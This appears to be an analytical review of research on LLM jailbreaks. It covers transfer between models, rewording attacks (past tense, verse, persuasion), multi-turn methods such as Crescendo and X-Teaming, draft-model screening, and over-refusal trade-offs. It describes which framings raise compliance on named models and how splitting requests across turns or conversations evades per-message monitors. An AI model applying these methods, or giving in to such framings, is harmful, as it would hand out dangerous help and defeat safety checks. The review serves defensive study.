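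Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism. They measured how one class of jailbreak changes a model's activations, and found that they could use this change to make quite different classes less effective. Angell is less sure, and said in the talk that suffixes seem to interfere with the refusal direction but that persona attacks may work differently.

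### Where the explanations disagree

The two main explanations are partly compatible. Safety training has to build on the representations a model already has. If two models represent role play in similar ways and have learned from similar examples of refusal, their refusals may fail to generalize to the same role-play prompts. The ICLR paper attributes transfer to aligned representations rather than to safety training, but in the talk Angell described jailbreaks as exploiting a lack of generalization.

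The two explanations make different predictions about a model before and after refusal training. A member of Angell's audience pointed out that the two versions would represent ordinary prompts almost identically but refuse very differently. Their similarity on harmless prompts would suggest that jailbreaks transfer from the earlier version to the later one, while the safety-training account would suggest that many don't. Angell replied that finding any correlation using only harmless prompts was a stronger result than finding one with harmful prompts. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the counterexample, which Angell accepted someone could construct. If safety training can change whether jailbreaks transfer while barely changing similarity on ordinary prompts, that similarity can't be the whole explanation.

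*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a third account, based on where an attack acts. In its experiments, attacks that directly altered a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but didn't transfer to others. Attacks on the input can transfer because different models take the same kinds of input, which could help explain why some dissimilar models in Angell's study still had high transfer scores. In its tests on models that handle images, however, attacks on representations could also transfer if the models' internal geometries were similar enough. That fits the earlier finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that image jailbreaks transferred strongly only when they had been tuned on near-copies of the target.

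The disagreement affects what developers should do. On Wei and colleagues' account, safety training that covers a much wider range of inputs could help. Angell and colleagues argue that stronger training can't fix the underlying flaw, and recommend separate classifiers that developers can inspect and update independently. Their experiments show that similarity can help an attacker choose or build a useful source model, but they don't establish that training can't fix the flaw, because they didn't test whether broader safety training would have reduced transfer. As NIST cautioned, a classifier may also fail in the same cases as the model.

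### From small open models to deployed systems

The models in these studies are much smaller or older than the best systems of late 2026. The largest model Ball and colleagues studied had 13 billion parameters, and Angell said that suffix attacks no longer work well on most models. The finding that strong suffixes push a model away from refusal may still describe how those attacks work, but it is weak evidence about the attacks that succeed on current commercial models.

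The steadier relationship among Angell's larger models gives some reason to expect that similarity matters in commercial models too. Outsiders can observe whether a prompt transfers to a closed model, but they can't use the same method to check whether similar representations are the reason, because the method requires access to the model's activations.

Outer filters add another condition. For an attack to succeed on a filtered system, the model has to comply and the filters have to miss both the request and the answer:

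success rate with filters = rate at which the model complies × share of those cases that the filters miss

If a transferred prompt gets a harmful answer 40% of the time and the filters miss a tenth of those cases, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. Similarity between the source and target models helps predict only the 40% figure. None of these studies measured how often filters stop a prompt that transfers between models.

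### Using transfer as a defence

Transfer can also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a very small model answer each prompt before the main model sees it. If the small model's drafts are harmful, the prompt is probably an attack. The drafts can be low quality because users never see them.

The idea is a compromise between two existing kinds of filter. A filter that reads only the prompt is fast, but it can miss a harmful request that looks innocent. One such filter, LlamaGuard 2, caught 71.6% of the prompts that one automated attack produced against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A filter that also reads the main model's answer has more information, but it can't run until the model has answered.

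Cai and colleagues first tested whether prompts written against three large models also worked on six small ones. With the suffix attack, the transfer rate reached 88% for some pairs of models. With another automated attack, which evolves readable prompts, the highest rate was 53% and most were below 20%. Rates that low would make the small models poor substitutes for the large ones, but the small models could still be used to screen prompts. Screening only requires that harmful prompts produce unsafe drafts more often than harmless prompts do, and harmless prompts almost never produced any.

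In the main tests, a model with 125 or 135 million parameters wrote 20 drafts, and LlamaGuard 2 checked each one. The system blocked the prompt if LlamaGuard 2 flagged at least four drafts (more than 15%). If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being unsafe, the system would block the prompt about 89% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would block the prompt about 13% of the time.

With the 125-million-parameter model, the screen missed an average of 32% fewer attacks than LlamaGuard 2 did when reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for suffixes and about 8% for the evolved prompts. Compared with LlamaGuard 2 reading the main model's answer, the average reduction was 17%, but the results varied too much to imply an improvement in every case. The screen took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to catch an attack, while waiting for the main model's answer took from several seconds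 to more than five minutes. The screen allowed 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as LlamaGuard 2. Those prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often the screen would block harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The screen may not depend on jailbreaks transferring. A model that small may produce something unsafe whenever a request is about a harmful subject, even without a jailbreak. Comparing its drafts for plain and attacked versions of the same requests would show how much the attack contributes. The screen would be useful for blocking harmful prompts under either explanation.

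An attacker who knows about the screen could look for prompts that work on the main model but produce harmless drafts. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different units. But Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and a tiny model may be unable to read a cipher that a large one understands. The tiny model's drafts would then probably be harmless nonsense. Neither of the two attacks used to evaluate the screen involved ciphers.

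## How much does rewording a request change which models comply?

Someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't always need a special program to search for a prompt. They can ask for the same thing as a poem, as a question about history or with some flattery attached. How well this works depends heavily on the model. Researchers can measure the difference by sending each model the same requests in two forms:

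sensitivity to reframing = share of reworded requests answered − share of plain requests answered

Suppose two models each answer 4 of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly. When the same requests are framed as fiction, the first model answers 6 and the second answers 46. Their sensitivities are therefore 2 and 42 percentage points, but they would appear equally safe in a test that used only plain requests.

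For a single kind of rewording, this is the resilience gap that Maple and colleagues use. It is a net figure, so a model that starts answering ten requests and stops answering ten others scores zero. For a fair comparison, the plain and reworded requests need the same number of tries. They also need to ask for the same thing, which is hard to guarantee.

### Past and future tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. It wrote up to 20 versions of each request, and a request counted as answered if the model being tested complied with any of them. The researchers repeated the test with questions about the future. The table shows the percentage of requests answered, as judged by GPT-4.

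| Model | Plain | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |

Llama was the most resistant to requests reworded in the past tense, and Claude to those reworded in the future tense. So a model can be sensitive to one kind of rewording and barely affected by a similar-looking one.

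Some of the increase comes from the repeated tries, but a single past-tense question still worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, far above 1%. The measured rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the 20-try rate for GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88%.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested newer models with 60 requests about crime, fraud and manipulation in West Africa, written in English and Hausa. Across GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, putting the requests in the past tense raised the share of unsafe answers from 60% to 84%. Putting them in the future tense lowered the share to 43%, whereas in 2024 that change had raised it on every model tested.

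In English, the past tense raised the rate of unsafe answers from 38% to 83% on GPT-5.1, from 60% to 85% on Claude and from 73% to 92% on Gemini. GPT-5.1's rate rose by far the most, but Gemini's could have risen by only 27 points because it already gave so many unsafe answers to plain requests. The past tense cut the number of safe answers by 73% for GPT-5.1, 69% for Gemini and 63% for Claude. With only 60 requests, these figures are too close to rank the models by sensitivity.

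The high starting rates also make this weak evidence about the most dangerous requests. The test included requests about cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters, which developers may not train models to refuse as firmly as requests about weapons.

### Requests in verse

The largest comparison of models under one kind of rewording is *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), by Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse, then sent the plain and verse versions of each request once to each of 25 models from nine providers. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 25 targets and one of the three judges, so three other models would have made a more independent panel.

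On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43%. The table shows how much that average conceals.

| Model | Plain (%) | Verse (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.8 | 76.7 | +67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.8 | 65.8 | +58.0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.9 | 55.4 | +52.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 43.4 | +38.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 23.3 | +19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 9.7 | +7.6 |
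| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 6.1 | +5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | −1.7 |

Qwen3 Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 are a real example of the two hypothetical models above. They gave unsafe answers to almost the same share of plain requests, but Qwen gave about 90 times as many unsafe answers as Claude when the requests were in verse. Verse worked as a jailbreak across many kinds of harm but not to any useful degree on some models, although the paper's title calls it universal. In a separate test with 20 handwritten poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 and GPT-5 Nano to none.

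Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably too low because they judged conservatively. But they also counted an answer as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request without giving usable instructions. The rates may therefore overstate how much practical help the models gave when asked in verse.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, examines the cause in one model, Qwen3 14B, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 10% in prose to 47% in verse. The researchers added or removed poetic features in 30 pairs of prompts. Adding rhyme to the plain requests turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but only because the researchers had replaced alarming words with milder ones to make the lines rhyme. Swapping the explicit vocabulary between the poems and the prose also changed whether the model refused.

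No single poetic feature was necessary, which suggests that styles other than verse could also work. The group had already tried short stories on 26 models in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), and Sorokoletova and colleagues note that the stories did slightly better than verse.

### Newer models and other framings

The benchmark from Maple and colleagues covers eight open-weight models, including several released in 2026. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 36% of the time on average, compared with 11% for plain requests. Attacks that encoded the request or altered its characters or wording drew them only 12% to 15% of the time.

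Across all the attacks combined, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers than they did to plain requests. Older DeepSeek and Kimi models had done badly when requests were written in verse, but the tests of the older and newer models used different attacks, so this result doesn't show that the newer models resist verse. When the researchers checked the automated judge against human labels, they found it had flagged 38% of the safe answers as unsafe, so small gaps between models could easily come from the judge's errors.

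Less dangerous requests show the same pattern. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models will help with research misconduct. Models refused 79% of the most openly improper requests but only 28% of the most disguised ones. Disguising the requests lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate much more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Newer models refused more often overall, but they still refused disguised requests less often than open ones.

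### Persuasion

An attacker can also state the harmful request plainly and add a social reason to comply. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried seven persuasion techniques from psychology on GPT-4o mini, and compliance rose from about 33% to 72%.

Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked for help making regulated drugs, and paired each prompt that used a persuasion technique with a similar one that didn't. Across 126,000 conversations, the techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every combination of model and technique, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of the 21. The researchers had chosen drugs that the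 models only sometimes refused to help make, so the result may not apply to requests that models always refuse.

The control prompts' success rates also ranged from 19% to 57%, even though they asked the same models about the same drugs. In the published example, the control for one technique is the plain request, and that control succeeded 47% of the time. Flattery and similar appeals raised compliance from 19% with their own control to 26%, which is apparently still lower than the rate for a plain request. Comparing each technique with its matched control isolates that technique's effect, but it doesn't show whether a persuasive prompt works better than a plain one.

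The same rewording can make one model comply more often and another less often. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) first made an exaggerated request and then retreated to a smaller one. Claude Opus 5 answered 29% of the smaller requests when asked directly and 66% after the exaggerated request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 25% to about 2%. The requests were for harsh opinions about types of institution, so the result is more about persuasion than about obtaining dangerous help.

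Models from one developer can also differ. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classify it that way. The three models' results differed more under persuasion than under automated adaptive attacks. On Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 16% of requests about criminal and economic harm, and on 46% in a narrower category about psychological manipulation.

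### Why models differ

Rewording probably affects models differently in part because their developers include different forms of harmful request in safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense questions. On requests that the training hadn't included, the success rate of past-tense rewording fell from 74% to as low as 0%. The model's original training hadn't taught it to refuse these questions, which is an example of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

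If developers train a model on one form at a time, they have to guess which form attackers will use next. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a more general approach, which trains a model to give a disguised request the same refusal it gives the plain version. The training data must still include examples of disguises, so the approach's value depends partly on whether the model also learns to refuse requests in disguises it hasn't seen.

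Provider was a better guide than model size to how much verse raised compliance. The average rise was 3 points for Anthropic's models and 62 for DeepSeek's. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may resist verse because they can't work out the request, and GPT-5 Nano was less affected than GPT-5. But the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models was more affected, with a rise of 19 points against 8 for gpt-oss-120b. Google's three models were all within two points of each other.

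Reasoning before answering sometimes helps models resist jailbreaks. When requests were written in verse, Kimi K2 gave unsafe answers 65% of the time and Kimi K2 Thinking 39%, although their rates for plain requests were similar. These are separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Cisco made a closer comparison using the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks was 45 points lower with reasoning switched on.

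But reasoning can also produce a justification for answering. o1's reasoning summaries often included a warning that a past-tense question might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was about history. Its answers tended to be less specific than those of other models, so the success rate alone probably understates the benefit of reasoning.

The effect of rewording may also depend on whether a safeguard checks the request or the answer. The input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense versions. A filter that checks the answer should be harder to fool this way, because weapon-making instructions look much the same whatever the tense of the question. This is a prediction, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't compare the two kinds of filter, and it may not hold if the answer is written in verse or otherwise disguised.

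### When answering is the right response

Some reworded requests are less harmful than the originals. A question about how people once made a weapon could come from a history student, and a general answer might give an attacker nothing useful. If a model answers that question but refuses a direct request for instructions, its sensitivity score goes up even though it has behaved sensibly.

Rewording a request can greatly change whether models comply. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries, while random variation in their refusals would have produced only about 29. These answers shouldn't be counted as jailbreaks, because the requests were harmless or controversial rather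 than clearly harmful. Jordan also didn't test rewordings that still asked for something usable.

*DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to write misleading arguments under seven framings, raises a similar problem. When the request was for teaching material, four models almost never refused, but they labeled the fallacy in 89% to 99% of the arguments they wrote. Counting only refusals would suggest that the safeguards had collapsed, even though labeled arguments are much less suitable for misleading people.

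This objection applies less to answers that contain working instructions. A judge can distinguish these from other answers by scoring what an answer would let someone do, however the question was worded. Maple and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2: 0 for no help, 1 for background or common knowledge, and 2 for detail that someone could act on. A general history of a weapon would score 1 and a usable recipe would score 2, regardless of tense. Their final verdict can also count an answer as unsafe because it endorses the harm, so a study of practical misuse would need to report the help score separately.

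### The cost of refusing too much

Training a model to refuse more can make it less sensitive to rewording, but it may then refuse harmless requests too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense questions, mixing examples of these refusals with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They then tested the model on 100 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

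| Refusals in the training data (%) | Past-tense attacks that worked (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

With the 2% mixture, the model blocked most of the attacks and refused few of the harmless requests. When it blocked the rest, it also refused about one in five of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve this trade-off.

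The harmless requests also need to be in the same form as the attacks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, propose measuring

harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

with both kinds of request reworded in the same way. They tested four small open-weight models on text whose letters they had replaced with look-alike characters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5 7B refused 91%, so Llama appears slightly safer. But Llama also refused 99% of the harmless requests, while Qwen refused 30%. Llama's harm gap was therefore zero, down from 82 points in plain text, and Qwen's was 61 points.

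The best result in the verse study, from Claude Haiku 4.5, has the same problem. Bisconti and colleagues sent only harmful requests, so the model may have recognised the harm in the poems, or it may have refused almost anything written in verse. Testing it on harmless requests in verse would show which.

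## Do several turns of conversation break models that refuse a single prompt?

Multi-turn attacks have a reputation for breaking models that refuse single prompts, but few studies isolate the effect of the conversation itself. *M2S* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which people got harmful answers to more than 70% of requests over several turns, while automated single-turn attacks on strong defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. The people were also experts, could adapt to each reply, and sent more messages than a single-turn attack does, so the comparison doesn't show how much the conversation itself contributed.

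### Why a conversation could work better

An attacker can divide a harmful request among several messages in a conversation that each look innocent, so a filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing to block. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and found that for many, a monitor would have to read the whole conversation to see where it was heading. Some attackers split the task among separate conversations and combine the answers afterwards, so even a monitor that reads each conversation in full could miss the attack.

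A chat model's earlier answers also shape its later ones, because it writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far, including its own words. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model may be less likely to refuse the next step once it has accepted part of the attacker's framing or supplied some background.

Refusals stay in the conversation too, and they can hinder the attacker. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b rarely did. Continuing a conversation may therefore help or hurt the attacker, depending on the model.

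The attacker also learns from each reply what the model will and won't discuss, but adaptive single-turn attacks have this advantage too.

### Turns are also attempts

An attack with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57). If those tries are the eight turns of a conversation, a researcher could report that the attack succeeds 10% of the time in one turn and 57% of the time in eight. The conversation would seem to add 47 percentage points, even though it has no effect at all in this example. A fairer measure allows the same number of messages, *K*, either way:

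conversation effect = success rate of *K*-message conversations − success rate of *K* separate one-message tries

If the eight-turn conversations succeeded 70% of the time, the conversation effect would be 13 points, not 60. For a fair comparison, the same judge should score both the conversations and the separate tries, and the tries should be adaptive if the conversations are.

Li and colleagues came close to this comparison. They asked four models for harmful content in three ways: once, repeatedly with slight rewording after each refusal, and after gradually leading up to it from safe, related topics. The last two methods produced conversations of similar length. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

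| Target | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Approached gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repetition added 2 to 6 points, and the gradual approach added 39 to 62. This is good evidence that the content of the messages matters more than their number.

However, repetition is a poor substitute for separate attempts. Three independent tries with a 12% chance each would succeed at least once 32% of the time, well above the 18% measured on GPT-4o. The same difficult requests may have kept failing, or each refusal may have made the next one more likely. A determined attacker using single prompts would start over with a substantially different prompt, which the experiment didn't test.

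In another experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the number of turns and varied only how harmful the preparatory questions were. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more harmful, 46% when they all stayed mild and 48% when they came in random order. Mild questions worked just as well as increasingly harmful ones on two Vicuna models, and so did randomly ordered questions on Mistral. The choice and order of questions therefore mattered on some models but hardly at all on others that were easy to break anyway.

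A study by He and colleagues tested single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same models and requests, but the attacks used different numbers of calls to the target model. Two of the multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, also appear in other studies. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, and X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and revise the conversation. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

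| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-turn search | 71 | 47 | 4 | 41 |
| Crescendo | 56 | 22 | 8 | 29 |
| X-Teaming | 44 | 36 | 35 | 38 |

On average, the multi-turn attacks had no advantage. On gpt-oss-20b, though, X-Teaming succeeded about nine times as often as the best single-turn attack, and the difference in calls may account for part of that gap. A model that refuses nearly all single-turn attacks can therefore still break over several turns. Attack models trained specifically for multi-turn attacks did much better, with average success rates between 65% and 87%, but they had the advantage of that training as well as the extra turns.

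### Budgets and judges

MT-JailBench, released in May 2026, takes multi-turn attacks apart so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions. It divides each attack into five modules:

- **Attack strategy** is the overall plan for the conversation.
- **Prompt generation** writes the messages.
- **Prompt refinement** rewrites a message that didn't work.
- **Flow control** decides whether to continue, retry, go back or stop.
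- **The evaluation function** is the judge.

Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used public set. They first used the attacks' original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then allowed at most 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

The smaller budget cut X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-5 from 57% to 32% and another attack's from 81% to 46%. Crescendo's rate barely changed (24% and 25%). Some of the attacks had therefore looked strong partly because they searched so much.

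The choice of judge could matter even more. Each attack came with its own judge, so Zhang and colleagues rescored the original conversations and counted a success only when three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, one attack's success rate fell from 87% to 18%, while Crescendo's fell from 74% to 65%. With both the smaller budget and the stricter scoring, the five attacks' success rates on GPT-5 fell from 24–81% to 8–25%. Crescendo rose from fourth place to first on GPT-4o. Requiring all three judges to agree may undercount successes, because a harmful answer isn't counted if even one judge misses it.

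Crescendo and X-Teaming did best under these stricter conditions, and both write each message in light of the conversation so far. The other three attacks plan their messages in advance and revise the ones that fail. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's prompt generator with those of other attacks, it succeeded much less often. This supports the idea that adapting to the model's answers helps, although the prompt generators differ in other ways too. The benchmark doesn't include single-turn attacks with the same budget, so it can't show how much the conversation adds.

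The researchers then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to build a new attack. They ran it and the two original attacks on 21 models under a controlled budget, with a single judge. The table shows success rates in percent for nine of the models.

| Target | Combined attack | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 21 | 1 |
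| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 52 | 36 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64 | 63 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81 | 50 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | 65 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86 | 73 | 53 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99 | 87 | 96 |

Across the 21 models, the combined attack's success rate ranged from 18% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% on Ministral 3 8B. On Haiku, X-Teaming succeeded on only one of 159 requests and Crescendo on 34, so testing with X-Teaming alone might have made the model look almost immune. Haiku had also given unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests written in verse, so resistance to one kind of single prompt is a poor guide to how a model will do in a conversation.

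### Conversations written in advance

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 10,389 attack conversations, each with two to six turns. The attacker's messages don't depend on the target's replies. These conversations succeeded more often than single-turn prompts that another program had written for the same harmful requests, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

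The way the researchers selected the conversations probably exaggerates this gap. They kept newly generated conversations only if these succeeded in at least three-quarters of tests across several open-weight models and judges, while the single-turn prompts didn't have to meet this standard. Looking at the categories with the lowest single-turn scores also favours the conversations, because some of those scores were probably low by chance.

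A smaller experiment used 50 new requests and didn't select conversations that had already worked. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Target | Original request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 21 | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 15 | 17 |

The gains from two to six turns were between 3 and 13 points, and going beyond six turns didn't consistently help. The baseline was the original request, not a single-turn attack, so some of the gain may have come from the rewording alone.

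Repeating the whole conversation can also raise the success rate a lot. On Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark's conversations succeeded 68% of the time with one try and 94% with ten, as judged by Llama Guard. The number of turns stayed the same, so the increase came from the extra attempts.

Human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard on 93% of the Llama answers they checked, but no judge was reliable on every target. On the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard put the success rate with one try at 83%, while a GPT judge put it at 27%. The reviewers agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers but only 13% of DeepSeek's. Relying on a single judge could therefore make two models look very different when they aren't.

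### Why failed conversations are longer

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, studied 7,525 conversations that used the Crescendo attack on four open-weight models. The attack succeeded 69.6% of the time overall, with rates from 48% to 81% depending on the model. Successful attacks took an average of 3.3 turns, while every failed one ran to the eighth turn.

The experiment's rules make failed attacks longer, because a conversation stops when the attack succeeds and otherwise continues to the limit of eight turns. The difference in length is therefore not evidence that long conversations make models more resistant.

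The averages alone don't show that earlier turns made later ones more or less likely to succeed. If every turn had about a 14% chance of success regardless of what came before, about 70% of the conversations would succeed within eight turns. The successful ones would take an average of 3.7 turns, which is not far from the actual average of 3.3.

Ozmen and Majumdar discovered the problem when they trained classifiers to predict which attacks would succeed from how the conversation moved between topics and wordings. The classifiers scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the researchers attribute about 95% of their ability to separate successes from failures to the length of the conversations.

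They then kept only the 2,926 conversations that reached a sixth turn and cut them to six turns. The classifiers' average scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, one classifier still scored 0.61, so the opening contains some information about the outcome. That information may partly be about which request or target the conversation involves, since some are easier than others, rather than how well the attacker is steering the model.

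Of the conversations that reached a sixth turn, 21.9% eventually succeeded. This is a success rate of about 8% per turn over the last three turns, compared with about 17% per turn over the first five. The drop could mean that the models were becoming more resistant, but it would also happen if attacks had already succeeded on the easier requests and weaker models.

### Success on the first message

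A multi-turn test can also find jailbreaks that didn't need a second turn. In March 2026, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the most capable models available. An attacking model had up to ten rounds to obtain each of five kinds of harmful content from each target. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, two with Claude and one with each of the others.

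Three of the four successes came in the first round, after a single message. The fourth, on GPT-5.2, came in the second round, after the attacker had reframed its request as a security exercise. In the other 11 conversations, the targets' answers settled into refusal instead of gradually becoming more harmful.

This is only weak evidence that frontier models withstand sustained pressure. Each model was tested in only one conversation per request, which is too few to rank the models. The attacker was also unreliable because it was trained for single messages. In longer preliminary runs, it drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. In the main experiment, it refused to write an attack in three of the rounds against Gemini. The targets may therefore have appeared more resistant than they were because the attacker failed.

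### How much of the conversation is needed?

An attack may take five turns to find but fewer to repeat. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured the difference in October 2026. They took successful attacks, removed messages from the beginning and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target wrote new answers each time. They defined

effective horizon = smallest number of final messages that achieves the original score

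Suppose an attack succeeds on its fifth message. If sending only the fifth message fails but sending the fourth and fifth succeeds, the effective horizon is 2 messages, or 40% of the original conversation.

Wei, Lee and Erichson tested X-Teaming and an attack model trained for multi-turn attacks. In successful attacks with three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged about 50% to 60% of the conversation. In a larger test of X-Teaming, it averaged 51% across 111 successful five-turn attacks, or between two and three messages.

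Two-turn attacks needed an average of 73% of their messages for X-Teaming and 68% for the trained attacker. Each attack needed either one message (50%) or both (100%), so the second message must have been enough by itself in about 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for the trained attacker. Those were single-turn jailbreaks that the attacker found on the second turn.

The first half of a conversation may still have helped the attacker find the messages that eventually worked. Once the attacker has those messages, repeating the attack can take less effort than discovering it. The original conversation therefore has more turns than the jailbreak needs. But the longer attacks usually needed more than their final message, so extra attempts can't explain all of their success.

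The method probably makes attacks look shorter than they are. A model's answers vary, and each shortened version gets a chance to succeed by luck. The average also leaves out attacks that no replay could reproduce.

He and colleagues got a similar result by removing one earlier turn at a time and asking the target for a new final answer. Successful attacks still succeeded after 53% of the removals, and failed attacks succeeded after about 6%. Some of these new successes may have come from removing an unhelpful message, but others may have occurred only because the model had another chance to answer.

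### Which models held out?

The October study also covers the newest models in these studies. X-Teaming had five turns to obtain a harmful answer to each of the 159 HarmBench requests, then five more if those failed. Wei, Lee and Erichson compared continuing the whole conversation with returning to its most promising point and keeping only the messages needed to reach it. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attack had succeeded.

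| Target | First five turns | Five more, full history | Five more, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 22 | 34 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15 | 18 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 | 34 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 55 | 64 |
| Qwen3 30B | 68 | 81 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 91 | 96 |

The shortened history worked better on every model, which suggests that earlier failures can hinder the attacker. But finding which messages to keep also took extra calls to the target, so part of the difference between the last two columns may be another effect of extra attempts.

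GPT-5.6 Luna resisted X-Teaming for five turns on 86% of the requests, but on only 66% when the attack ran longer with a shortened history. A different attack succeeded 8% of the time after five turns. After five more turns, it succeeded 15% of the time with the full history and 25% with a shortened one. A claim that a model withstood a multi-turn test means little unless it specifies the attack and the number of messages.

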